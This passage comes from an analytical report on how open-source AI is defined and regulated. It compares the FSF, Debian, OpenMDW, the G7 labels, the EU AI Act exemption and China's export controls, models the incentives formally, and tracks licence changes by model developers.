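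Some critics ask for too much. The critic who wrote the forum reply wanted the OSI to prove its case by showing that training with the original data and training without it "produce the same model weights". Even the original developer might fail that test. Different generations of graphics chips round numbers slightly differently, so repeating a training run on newer chips can produce different weights even with the same data and code. A better test is whether the two models perform about equally well.

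Few people could afford to retrain a leading model, so publishing the data would not put a small company on equal terms with the model's maker. But searching the data is far cheaper than training on it. A university that could never rebuild Kimi could still look for private records, test questions or a suspicious document. For the largest models, the case for publishing data is therefore more about study than modification. For small models, which a university can afford to retrain, it is about both.

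### The Free Software Foundation and the Conservancy

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) says that a machine-learning application is not free unless all its training data, and the scripts that process the data, respect the four freedoms. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes the FSF as saying that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold medical training data. In the FSF's view, the application would still be nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable" if it did a specialised job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. Even then, its software would have to be free, and users would have to receive it in a form that let them train it further, retrain it differently from scratch, or both.

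A forum reply in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* welcomes the FSF's position as very similar to the OSI's. The OSI would let a hospital call its model open source, but the FSF would not let it call the model free, even though the two organisations might give the hospital similar practical advice. The reply also says that the FSF does not unequivocally demand data with the four freedoms, which is hard to reconcile with the FSF's statement about "all" training data.

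In February 2025, two FSF staff members, Kooyman and Siewicz, presented *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*. They called the criteria a work in progress and said that the FSF had no deadline. They had settled that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain from scratch, but not whether it is morally justifiable to use an application whose training data is unavailable. The FSF's April 2026 statement about Responsible AI Licences, which Slashdot reproduces in part, again lists "complete training inputs" among the things users need. The FSF's position on data does not seem to have softened, though this statement is not a finished standard.

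The Software Freedom Conservancy, the charity where Bradley Kuhn works, published a statement three days before the OSI released the OSAID. It had convened a committee in 2022, after Microsoft's GitHub announced Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. The committee described an ideal assistant whose developer would publish all the software, weights and training data under free and open-source software (FOSS) licences. The assistant would also help users work out which licence applied to its output, since models sometimes repeat parts of their training data word for word.

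Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) says that the statement is neither prescriptive nor definitional. The committee wanted to avoid a "race-to-the-bottom" standard that would set the minimum activists would accept and so endorse what companies were already doing. It conceded that its ideal might seem unrealistic, but said that most proposals in the history of free software had seemed so too.

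One of the statement's conditions is odd for a free-software group: people would use the ideal assistant only to write FOSS, "and never for proprietary software". A licence with this condition would restrict a field of endeavour and so fail criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition (OSD). The condition does less harm in a description of an ideal than it would in a licence, but nobody could turn the whole statement into a standard for open-source models without dropping the rule against such restrictions, which these organisations have defended for decades.

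### Perens and Brock

Bruce Perens, who wrote the OSD, thinks AI needs no separate definition. FOSS Force quotes his rule that a system's infrastructure software must comply with the OSD, and so must its training data, because the data is the model's source code. Schneier makes the same comparison, arguing that developers program a neural network by choosing what it learns from.

The comparison is partly persuasive, because changing the data changes the model much as changing the source code changes a program. But turning source code into a working program usually costs little, whereas turning data into a leading model is very expensive. Perens's rule also does not mention the weights. Read literally, it could allow a developer to publish the data and code but keep the weights, even though most people would find such a release useless. The analogy also fits fine-tuning poorly, because there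 the programmer changes the weights.

Perens later raised another problem, which FOSS Force reports in its anniversary article on the OSAID. In his view, if an AI system remembers its conversations, its users become contributors, and many of them would rather keep what they say private. This applies to a service whose developer stores conversations or trains on them, but not to a model that someone downloads and runs alone, because talking to the model does not change its weights.

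Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK and used to sit on the OSI's board, rejects the idea of defining open-source AI. Brock told FOSS Force that openness is meaningful only for separate components, such as software, data and weights, because each involves different rights and needs different licences. She thinks people should use the existing definitions for software and data, and write a new one for models only where there is a gap. OpenUK avoids the term "open source AI" wherever it can. This approach would make it easy to describe what a developer has released, but it would not establish whether the release was complete enough to study or rebuild the system.

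### Debian's withdrawn proposal

Debian came close to voting on this question in 2025. On 21 April it opened discussion of a general resolution, a vote of the project's developers, on how its guidelines apply to AI models. Mo Zhou proposed the text, and eight other developers seconded it. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) covers models released under an acceptable licence but without the original training data or training program. Zhou's Proposal A would have declared that these models do not meet Debian's guidelines and kept them out of "main", the part of the archive that makes up Debian itself. It left open whether they could go into the separate non-free area.

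Zhou recognised that the proposal was stricter than the OSI's rule. Debian's *Appendix C.1 -- Related Efforts for Reference* notes that models which do not meet the proposal's requirements may still comply with the OSAID. The proposal also thanked companies for releasing models under permissive licences, calling this generous given what the models cost to make.

The discussion raised practical questions that Zhou's text did not answer. geofft (2025) went through several of them in a comment on the Linux news site LWN, *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*. One developer, Ian Jackson, thought the proposal obviously meant that the training data had to be in main too. Another, Stefano Zacchiroli, had asked whether Debian should package datasets, host them separately, or link to someone else's server. Debian relies on other organisations to copy its archive, and a dataset of many terabytes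 could overwhelm them.

It was also unclear which licences were acceptable. Anyone can read a public web page, but its author may not have licensed it for copying, so Debian could not put it in main. It was unclear, too, how Debian would treat a model that runs on free software but can only be retrained with CUDA, NVIDIA's proprietary software for its chips.

A rival proposal from Thorsten Glaser went further. It treated anything a generative model produces as derived from the model's training data, so a program written with the help of a non-free model could not enter main. geofft called this "hugely impractical", since many programmers already used such tools. But Glaser's proposal might have been more lenient than Zhou's towards models with non-free but redistributable data, which it seemed to allow into "contrib", Debian's area for free programs that depend on non-free material.

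Some developers doubted that data needed the same rules as code. Zacchiroli considered non-open data "less nasty" than non-free code. A reply in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) observed that Debian is unusual in applying its guidelines to every file it distributes. Many other projects apply similar rules only to programs and accept non-free data, such as the artwork in games.

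Debian also already distributed some machine-learning software to which a strict rule might have applied. LWN's *Distributions quote of the week* (2025) quotes the developer Russ Allbery as saying that perhaps Debian's members had been "ethical hypocrites all along". Allbery was sympathetic to requiring source code for everything, including training data, but wanted people to be sure what they were agreeing to.

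According to a message quoted in *General Resolution* (2025), Zhou thought Proposal A was ready but the alternatives were not, and did not want to rush the opponents writing them. Zhou then withdrew the proposal because the community was "underprepared" and a vote would have produced a less convincing result. In *withdrawing Proposal A*, Allbery (2025) agreed and added that people often don't engage with an issue until somebody formally proposes a vote. In *Withdrawing my option*, Hartman (2025) also withdrew an alternative on 8 May to make an accidental vote less likely. That alternative had too few supporters to reach the ballot.

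Debian therefore neither adopted nor rejected the requirement. Its developers voted on AI in August 2026, but Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) concerned the use of language models in the project.

### Grading a release instead

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires the training data only for the highest of its three classes. A hospital that trained a model on its patients' notes could reach the middle one without publishing the notes.

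A model's class in the framework does not always show whether the model is open source under the OSAID. The hospital could satisfy the OSAID without reaching the top class, because the OSAID does not require it to publish the notes. But reaching the middle class would not be enough, because the OSAID also requires the code that filtered the notes and a complete description of them.

A developer who uses the framework also has to license several kinds of material, and *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* (Caldeira, 2025) explains that different components may need different licences. Dolan, who submitted OpenMDW to the OSI for the Linux Foundation, says academic researchers found it hard to work out which licence applied to which part and wanted a single licence for the whole release.

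### The OpenMDW licence

OpenMDW is the Linux Foundation's answer to that request. It applies to the "Model Materials", meaning the model and any related data, documentation and software the developer supplies. Recipients may use all of this without restriction under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law. If they pass any of it on, they must include the licence and the original notices. The licence places no conditions on the model's output.

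OpenMDW does not require a developer to supply anything in particular. A company can use the licence to publish only a model's weights, or to publish the weights, code and complete dataset. The licence is spreading, though mostly through a few publishers. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) reports 48 groups of models and releases from 12 publishers by the end of August.

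Antipov (2026), in *Слово «open» стало любимым маркетингом ИИ*, described the OSI's review of OpenMDW-1.1 on 16 September, about a month after the Linux Foundation submitted the licence. The OSI had not yet announced a decision. The main dispute was over a clause under which anyone who sues claiming that the Model Materials infringe a patent or copyright loses all their rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. Version 1.0 covered only patent claims, and version 1.1 added copyright.

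This addition affects users whose own work may be in the training data. For example, a publisher might run its customer service on an OpenMDW model and then discover that the model can reproduce long passages from its books. If the publisher sues, claiming that the model infringes its copyright, it loses the right to use the model. A suit that challenged only the copying during training might not trigger the clause. The publisher would also find it hard to know in advance whether it might need to sue, because the licence does not require the developer to disclose what was in the training data.

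In the replies to Dolan, a reviewer who signed as Simon knew of no OSI-approved licence that withdrew rights because of a copyright claim, and argued that withdrawing them took away the freedom to run the software. Pamela Chestek, who chaired the OSI's licence committee during the Cryptographic Autonomy License review, told Dolan that a user could lose an entire business for failing to do something impossible. On 24 August, Dolan answered part of Chestek's criticism by arguing that if a release includes someone else's MIT-licensed work, everyone who receives a copy still has the original author's permission under the MIT licence, whatever happens to their rights under OpenMDW.

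The reviewers also discussed which standard to apply. McCoy Smith, who had won a seat on the OSI's board in 2025, wrote that the OSI judges AI licences against both the OSD and the OSAID. Richard Fontana replied that the OSI is also supposed to consider whether a licence provides software freedom. OSI approval would mean only that OpenMDW's terms are acceptable. For a model under OpenMDW to satisfy the OSAID, its developer would still have to release the code and information about the training data.

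### A threshold or a scale

The OSI insists that open source is a threshold that a system either meets or does not. Its 2025 report compares AI with Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems with very different licences. Both qualify as open source, and nobody needs to decide which is more open. The advantage of a threshold is that a company cannot publish a few files and call its product "partly open source".

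Others think AI models vary too much for a single definition. Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the database company Percona, said in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* that the OSI should have helped define a "spectrum" and called its approach "one size fits all". The G7 ministers also wrote that an AI's openness is "not binary". Their framework, which they describe as a non-binding reference, sorts models by their weights, deployment code, training code, training data and use restrictions.

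RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) explains the G7's four labels. "Weights Available AI" has restrictive terms, while "Open Weights AI" has an open-source licence but lacks the training code and data. "Open Source AI" adds the full training code, and "Open Source AI with Open Data" also adds the data. RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, applied the labels to 40 models that were not closed. Half were Weights Available and half were Open Weights, so none qualified for either open-source label. RedMonk left out Olmo and Pythia, which it did not consider competitive with the others. Someone choosing among those 40 models can't use the OSI's threshold to tell them apart, but can at least use the G7 labels to separate the restrictive licences from the open ones.

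Grading models by how open they are is compatible with setting a threshold for open source. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which still treats open source as a threshold, worked with the G7 for three months on its framework. But grading does not settle the dispute over training data. The G7 ministers still had to decide which label would be the first to contain the words "open source", and they chose one that does not always require the data. Someone who thinks the data is the source code will object to that label for the same reason they object to the OSAID.

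RedMonk proposes letting "open weights" become the usual term for AI and keeping "open source" for code. It suggests that a strict definition few models satisfy may not be a bad thing. This approach would protect the older term and suit Brock, who already avoids "open source AI". But the OSI would lose most of its influence over what AI developers publish, unless some of them wanted the stricter label enough to release their code and data.

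FOSS Force also describes an Open Weight Definition, which adapts the OSD's ten criteria to weights and does not require training data. The table compares it with the other standards. "Not required" means only that a developer can meet the standard without publishing that part.

| Standard | Weights | Code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAID 1.0 | Required, on OSI-approved terms | All code for preparing data, training and running the system | Complete description and lists of obtainable data; the data itself may stay private |
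| FSF's criteria (unfinished in February 2025) | Required | Required, as free software | Required, with the four freedoms; some nonfree exceptions may be excusable |
| Conservancy's ideal programming assistant | Required, under a FOSS licence | Required, under a FOSS licence | Required, public and under a FOSS licence |
| Debian's Proposal A (withdrawn) | Under a licence that meets Debian's guidelines | Original training program required | Original data required; hosting and licence unclear |
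| Perens's rule | Not mentioned | Infrastructure software must meet the OSD | Required, and must meet the OSD |
| Open Weight Definition | Required, in the form people actually use | Not required | Not required |
| Model Openness Framework, lowest class | Final weights | Architecture | Documentation only |
| Model Openness Framework, middle class | Final weights | Architecture, training and testing code | Documentation only |
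| Model Openness Framework, top class | Final weights and checkpoints | Architecture, training and testing code | Required |
| G7 "Weights Available AI" | Required, but terms may be restrictive | Code for running the model | Not required |
| G7 "Open Weights AI" | Required, under an open-source licence | Code for running the model | Not required |
| G7 "Open Source AI" | Required, under an open-source licence | Code for training and running the model | Required unless publication is legally or technically impossible |
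| G7 "Open Source AI with Open Data" | Required, under an open-source licence | Code for training and running the model | Required, under an open licence |
| OpenMDW-1.1 (a licence only) | Covered if the developer supplies them | Covered if the developer supplies it | Covered if the developer supplies it |

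## How do laws turn a definition into an incentive?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) can do little more than criticise a developer that misuses the term "open source", but a government can excuse developers of open models from duties that other developers have to meet. The European Union already does this, and China has proposed something similar for exports. Both require less code and data than the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), so a developer can gain the legal benefit without meeting the OSI's standard.

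### The EU exemption

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including by download. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes about that much computation.

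Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless they have "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models.

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
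| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

The saving is probably modest. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. A developer that publishes a good technical report has already written much of this. A small laboratory in Seoul or Toronto may care more about not having to appoint a representative in the EU.

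The Act gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and innovation, and a developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information is already being transparent. The second reason is only partly convincing, because those three things reveal little about how the developer trained the model. A company can publish its weights, say almost nothing about training, and owe the authorities less documentation than a closed competitor. The Commission recognises this problem for copyright, and keeps the copyright policy and training summary compulsory because an open-source licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data.

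### Why the most advanced models lose it

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens},$$

where tokens are the units of text that the model reads in training. A model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters on each of 15 trillion tokens would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the line. With twice as many parameters and the same text, it would be over.

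The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as subject to these duties if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

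The guidelines say only that an open-source licence is "not sufficient" to keep the exemption in these cases, seemingly because the exemption covers transparency paperwork, while the extra duties address danger. Publishing a model's weights lets other people test it, but does not ensure that anyone has done so before the weights can no longer be recalled.

Counting as open source therefore doesn't relieve a frontier company of these duties. People who fine-tune its model are in a better position, because they normally become providers under the Act only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A hospital that trains a downloaded model on a few thousand notes will use far less.

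These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission promised that for the first year it would cooperate with developers, especially those that signed its code of practice. It gained the power to enforce the duties with fines on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Which licences qualify

The guidelines require a licence that lets people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or makes companies ask for further permission once they have a certain number of users. This is close to what the Open Source Initiative (OSI) wanted. In its 2025 report, the OSI argued that limits based on user numbers contradict the reasons for exempting open models, since a model that growing companies cannot use does less for innovation.

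The guidelines differ from the OSI on harmful uses. Under one paragraph, a licence should allow use without restrictions other than attribution and copyleft. A later paragraph lets developers add safety terms that "reasonably restrict usage" where a use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and must not unfairly target particular groups.

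A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) might therefore qualify in the EU even though it can never meet the OSI's definition. A RAIL with a narrow ban on helping people make weapons would have a good chance. One with the standard ban on using a model in immigration and asylum processes seems less likely to qualify, because that ban also covers harmless uses. Nobody can be sure, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

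The guidelines also describe open-source licensing as a use of copyright, although it is still unclear whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, people may not need the permission that the Act requires.

Under the other condition, the developer cannot charge for access, commercial use or support that people need to make the model work. It also cannot host the model only on a website that carries advertisements. It may sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the open version remains usable without them. Requiring personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure.

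That last exception matters because the Commission allows developers to verify who is downloading a model. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, quotes the OSAID's requirement that people be able to use a system "without having to ask for permission", which is hard to reconcile with an identity check. The check would also achieve little, because the licence has to allow redistribution, so the first person who passes can post a copy for everyone else.

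### The legal test and the OSAID

| | EU exemption | OSAID 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public, on OSI-approved terms |
| Architecture and code for running the model | Information on the architecture, and whatever people need to use the model | Complete source code |
| Training code | Not required | Required, including the code that filtered the data |
| Training data | Not required; every provider must publish a summary anyway | Complete description and lists of obtainable data |
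| Information on capabilities and limits | Required | Not required |
| Bans on harmful uses | Allowed if proportionate | Not allowed |
| Charging for the model | Not allowed | Not mentioned |
| Models with systemic risk | Excluded | No size limit or safety test |

The EU's requirements differ most from the OSAID's on training code and data. Phi-2 and Mixtral, which failed the OSI's trial reviews, already had most of what the EU requires. The EU's summary of training content also requires much less than the OSAID's data information. It has to be "sufficiently detailed", but not detailed enough for someone to build an equivalent model.

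The EU's exemption is stricter than the OSAID about charging money. The OSAID's four freedoms concern what people may do with a copy, and free-software groups have never objected to selling one. A developer that published everything but charged for the download could satisfy the OSAID and still lose the exemption.

The OSI had feared that regulators would write their own definition, and in effect they did. That definition gives developers a legal reason to choose a permissive licence but none to publish training code. For the exemption to deliver the transparency that justifies it, the Commission could make it conditional on developers describing their data as the OSAID requires. Whether developers would accept that condition depends on how much they value the exemption.

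Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, note that Singapore's framework for generative AI expects an open-source model to come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it, which is more than the OSAID requires. They also note that a 2023 US bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, suggested a possible exemption for open-source models but did not define them.

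### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, and the public consultation closed on 15 November.

The draft would ban some exports outright, including technology for generating malicious code with AI. It would restrict others, so that a company needs a licence. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, explains how the draft treats large models. A model trained on what the state classes as "core data" could not be exported, whatever its size. Training on less sensitive "important data" would make a model restricted. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, adds that a model would also be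 restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least $10^{26}$ FLOP
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models

What happens to a restricted model depends on how it leaves the country. The table follows *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), in which the state news agency Xinhua reports the commerce ministry's explanation.

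| How people abroad get a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface | Not controlled |
| In a lightweight version on their own device | Not controlled |
| From an open-source release that is already public | Not controlled |
| From a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| On a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
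| By installing an unreleased model on servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The ministry says that an automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it files the form. It wants to encourage an open-source "ecosystem", and 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes it as presenting AI as a force for shared prosperity and security. 玉渊谭天 adds that publishing the weights lets many more institutions look for dangers, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer. Publishing the weights does make testing more widely possible, but it also lets many more people look for uses that the developer would have refused.

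The explanation that 谢 and 黄 report does not define open source, and commentators in China use the term broadly. In 荣's analysis of four models, published weights are enough for a model to count as open source, and the training data is not required. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. The controls would barely affect the first two because they have open versions, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and cannot use the exemption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the limit at 1.6 trillion, and although it is in the world's top ten, its weights are already on Hugging Face under the MIT licence.

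Even with the exemption, a developer may have to register a new model before publishing it. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies while they wait for the final catalogue. 第一财经's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么* (2026) reports that the rule covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and that companies must judge for themselves whether it applies to them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is above the two-trillion limit, so Moonshot presumably had to register before publishing its weights in November.

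Registration seems to have been quick so far. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, less than a week after the rule took effect, and could release models openly and license them overseas. But the news comes from 玉渊谭天, which has an interest in showing that the system works, and two large companies may not be typical.

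The Chinese draft would give an incentive for openness to the developers whom the EU leaves out. Under EU law, a developer whose model crosses $10^{25}$ FLOP loses the benefit of being open. Under the Chinese draft, smaller models could usually be exported freely, so openness would be valuable only for a model large or capable enough to be restricted. A company that wants foreign banks to run such a model on their own servers could apply for an ordinary licence, or it could publish the weights and get an automatic one. Selling access through a programming interface would not require a licence, so the incentive is strongest where customers insist on running the model themselves.

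China may later restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that officials had discussed doing so with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. The Straits Times opinion piece *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing isn't stopping the outflow of models now but is making clear that it can. Even an automatic licence requires an application, and the government could later take longer to process applications.

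### The United States

In the US, the argument is more about where an open model comes from. On 20 November 2026, two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes the report's scope, which included whether US policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

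The investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the adoption of these models with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. It argues that models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

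The chairs also worry about dependence. They say some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If those licences define "large" by number of users, the models would also fail the EU's test.

The foreword's most concrete safety claim is about Zhipu, a Chinese developer under US trade restrictions. In September, an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had thought it too dangerous for general release. The foreword doesn't name the company that made the comparison, and it may well compete with Zhipu, but the US standards institute NIST identified the same Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

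*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's twelve recommendations. The two chairs want a programme to build American open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials" that would show which models a product contains. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Congress would have to turn most of these proposals into law.

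Under these proposals, a Chinese developer would gain nothing by being more open, because the ban would cover its models whether they had public data and an MIT licence or restrictive terms. Under the recommendations that Smalley lists, American developers would get support for publishing weights, whether or not they published anything else. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that takes a similar approach, promoting American open-source models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

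California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, does not reward openness either. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and as enacted in 2025 it has no exemption for models whose weights are public.

### A model of the incentive

An exemption can fail because its test is so easy that developers get the benefit for what they would have published anyway, or so hard that they give up on qualifying. Qiu and colleagues built a formal model to find the level of difficulty at which one problem gives way to the other.

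It has two players. A generalist develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist fine-tunes it for a particular market, as a company might adapt a language model for hospitals. Before they start, a regulator fixes a threshold $\theta$ for counting as open source and a penalty $p$ for falling short. In the EU, $p$ would be the cost of the duties that open models escape. The game then has three steps:

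1. The players bargain over $\delta$, the share of revenue that the generalist would receive from a closed model.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model, from $\omega = 0$ (no release) to $\omega = 1$ (everything public, with no restrictions on use).
3. The specialist improves the model's performance from $\alpha_0$ to $\alpha_1$. If the generalist released nothing, the specialist gets nothing.

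In the main version, revenue equals the final performance, $\alpha_1$. The generalist's payoff is

$$U_G = \big(\epsilon\omega + \delta(1-\omega)\big)\alpha_1 - \alpha_0\omega - c\,\alpha_1(1-\omega) - p\,[\omega < \theta].$$

The first term is income. As the model becomes more open, the generalist gives up its share of the revenue and gains a reputation worth $\epsilon$ per unit of performance. The second term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, and the third is the cost of hosting it, which falls as users take over that work. The last term is the penalty, which applies only if openness is below the threshold.

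The specialist's payoff is

$$U_D = \big(1-\delta(1-\omega)\big)\alpha_1 - \frac{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}{\omega} - c\,\alpha_1\omega.$$

Improvements cost more the larger they are, and much more if the model is nearly closed, because the cost is divided by $\omega$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha_1$ to zero gives the performance that the specialist will aim for:

$$\alpha_1^* = \alpha_0 + \frac{\omega\big(1-\delta(1-\omega)-c\,\omega\big)}{2}.$$

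The generalist anticipates this and compares its options. If it meets the threshold exactly, it avoids the penalty but loses some income. If it stays almost closed, it keeps the income and pays. Setting the two payoffs equal, with the same $\alpha_1$ in both, gives the smallest penalty that makes opening worthwhile:

$$p_{\min} = \theta\left(\delta + \frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1} - \epsilon - c\right)\alpha_1.$$

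A stricter definition raises openness only if the penalty for falling short of it is large enough. Suppose that $\delta = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $c = 0.01$ and $\alpha_0 = 1$, and that the specialist's improvements are small enough to treat $\alpha_1$ as 1. The minimum penalty is then $p_{\min} = 1.39\,\theta$, where $\theta$ is the openness threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the minimum is 0.278, so a penalty of 0.3 is enough to make the generalist open the model to that level. Doubling the threshold to 0.4 raises the minimum to 0.556. If the regulator leaves the penalty at 0.3, the generalist prefers to pay it, and openness falls almost to zero.

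Under the formula, developers with better starting models are harder to persuade. Their $p_{\min}$ is higher because they have more to lose by opening the model. A better reputation for being open lowers $p_{\min}$.

A rule's effects depend on how good the model is to begin with. For a weak model, a well-chosen rule can leave both players better off, because the specialist improves the model greatly once it has access. For a stronger model, a higher threshold that the generalist still meets helps the specialist but leaves the generalist worse off. If the threshold is so high that the generalist stops complying, the penalty makes both players worse off without making the model more open. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the generalist may withdraw the model.

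Qiu and colleagues compare their results with real releases, where better models tend to have more closed components. This pattern fits their results, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that companies keep valuable products private. The comparison does not test how developers respond to a change in the law.

### What the model assumes

The formula for $p_{\min}$ assumes that a developer who misses the threshold will keep its model almost closed, but many developers publish weights for reasons other than the exemption. Foster attributes much of this openness to competition for markets. If a regulator started asking for training code, a company that wants others to build on its model would lose the exemption and keep publishing the weights. The full model allows a generalist to choose partial openness without any regulation, but it has no competing generalists, and competition may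 be the most important reason for open releases today.

Measuring openness as a single number is also a drastic simplification. The EU and the OSI disagree about use restrictions and payment as well as about how much to publish, so their tests differ by more than the value of $\theta$. Because the reputational reward rises smoothly with $\omega$, a developer in the model gains nothing extra at the point where it earns the name "open source". The model can therefore represent a legal exemption, but not the extra reward for earning that name, which is the main thing the OSI has to offer.

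The most serious omission is the risk to other people, which appears in neither player's payoff, although the generalist's costs include some safety work before an open release. The finding that a rule leaves "both players" better off therefore doesn't account for the people whom a criminal might attack with the released AI model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume openness and performance are generally beneficial, and that a regulator would have to consider safety.

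One way to include it would be to subtract the expected harm to outsiders, $H$, from the players' combined payoff:

$$W = U_G + U_D - H(\omega, \alpha_1).$$

The existing analysis in effect sets harm, $H$, to zero. If harm rises with both openness and performance, a threshold that leads the developer to open a capable model could reduce $W$ even while both companies profit, and a threshold so strict that the developer keeps its model closed could be safer. If publishing data and code helps outsiders find and fix dangers, $H$ could instead fall as openness rises. A regulator choosing $\theta$ would need to know which is true for each part of a release.

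## Have the definitions changed what developers release?

The EU's exemption gives developers a legal reason to choose a permissive licence, but Alibaba and DeepSeek had already adopted such licences for some models before the Act's duties took effect in August 2025, and they also had commercial reasons to do so. A change in what developers release is therefore good evidence of a definition's influence only if it came after the definition and competition, cost or law doesn't explain it better.

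The Open Source Initiative's software definition could have affected releases through the OSI's list of approved licences, and its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) of October 2024 could have done so through its requirements for code and data information. A company might choose an approved licence just to attract users. But few users ask for the code a developer used to filter training data, and publishing it helps competitors, so if companies had begun to release that code after October 2024, the OSAID would be a likely reason.

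Developers' own explanations are also evidence. Elastic went back from MongoDB's SSPL to an approved licence in 2024, and the database company Redis also returned to an approved licence in May 2025. Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, wrote that he truly wanted the new code to be open source (quoted in Willison, 2026). The name itself seems to have mattered to Sanfilippo, at least, but AI developers mostly give other reasons for their release decisions.

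### The move to MIT and Apache 2.0

The developers of many of the best-known open-weight models used to write their own license terms. Several large developers have since switched to MIT or Apache 2.0, which are OSI-approved licenses, but others have switched from OSI-approved licenses to their own terms.

| Date | Model | Earlier terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2 | Alibaba's own licence | Apache 2.0, except for the largest version |
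| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | DeepSeek's own licence, with banned uses | MIT |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Weights not released | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2025 | Mistral's Devstral 2 | Apache 2.0, for a smaller model | MIT text, but closed to companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue |
| April 2026 | Google's Gemma 4 | Google's own licence | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | MIT text, but very large businesses had to display the model's name | Moonshot's own licence; large hosting businesses need a separate agreement |
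| August 2026 | Meta's Muse Glimmer | Meta's Llama licences | Apache 2.0 |

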